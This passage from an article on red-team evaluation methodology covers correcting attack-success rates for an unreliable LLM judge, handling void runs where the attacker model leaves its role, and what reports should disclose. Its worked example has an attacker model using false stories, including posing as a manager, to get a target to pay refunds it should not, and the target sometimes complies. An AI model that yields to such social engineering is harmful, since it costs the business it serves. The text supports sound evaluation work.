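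The judge was so poor that no calculation fully corrected the comparison. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but left an interval of more than 50 points in either direction. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead.

A reviewer should therefore estimate *J* separately for each target, with an interval for the difference. If that interval excludes zero, the correction should use separate error rates for each target. Sharing error rates may still be wrong if the interval includes zero, especially when the targets are nearly tied. On maths questions, Fiedler's two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals included zero, but correcting with shared error rates still produced a clear winner.

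### Void runs that depend on the target

Owiredu-Ashley suggests that something in Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals may have triggered the attacker to refuse as well. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, a target could cause void runs by refusing firmly. Discarding those runs would remove some of the evidence that the target is safe.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. An exclusion rule can break the first condition even when everyone applies it the same way. If one target's void runs are mostly difficult scenarios and another's are spread evenly, the two targets are no longer scored on the same mix of scenarios.

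Weighting can restore the planned mix. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 19 people had refused the HIV test, so the researchers gave more weight to tested participants who resembled those who refused. For the refund test, suppose 100 runs used a story about damaged goods and 100 used a false claim to be a manager. All 40 void runs were in the manager group. If 34 of the 100 damaged-goods runs and 6 of the 60 remaining manager runs succeeded, the unweighted success rate is 25%. Giving each story equal weight, as planned, lowers it to 22%.

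Weighting can't correct the result if the target's behaviour caused the void runs within each story. Repeating those runs until the attacker stays in role doesn't help either, because it still keeps only the conversations in which the attacker didn't give up. In that case, the reviewer has to rely on the bounds.

### What a report should disclose

For the refund test, the main result could read: "We planned 200 runs and marked 40 as void because the attacker left its role. The judge accepted 60 of the other 160 (37.5%). Correcting for the judge's measured errors gives 25%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 40%. The estimate for all 200 runs would be 20% if every void run had failed and 40% if every void run had succeeded."

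The rest of the report should give:

- the number of planned, completed and void runs for each target and scenario, with the void rule and the date when the designers fixed it;
- the raw rate next to the corrected one, and the results under any other exclusion rule that a reasonable reader might prefer;
- the exact models, prompts and settings for every role, including what the judge could see;
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each target, with intervals and the number of labelled successes and failures behind them;
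- how the reviewers chose the labelled runs, and whether the people who labelled them could see the verdicts;
- which kinds of uncertainty the interval covers, since the one above allows for limited runs and labels but not for void runs;
- how the reviewers searched for leaks, what they found, and which runs they discarded or repeated as a result;
- who can inspect the logs, and whether the target's developer could block publication. METR, for instance, states that OpenAI had to approve its post, and that the review didn't change its conclusions.

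Fiedler adds that when the judge turns out to be poor, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than pick the correction that gives the most favourable figure. Given the interval above, the refund test can't support the claim that the target resists 75% of attacks, but it can support the claim that the target sometimes pays refunds when it shouldn't.
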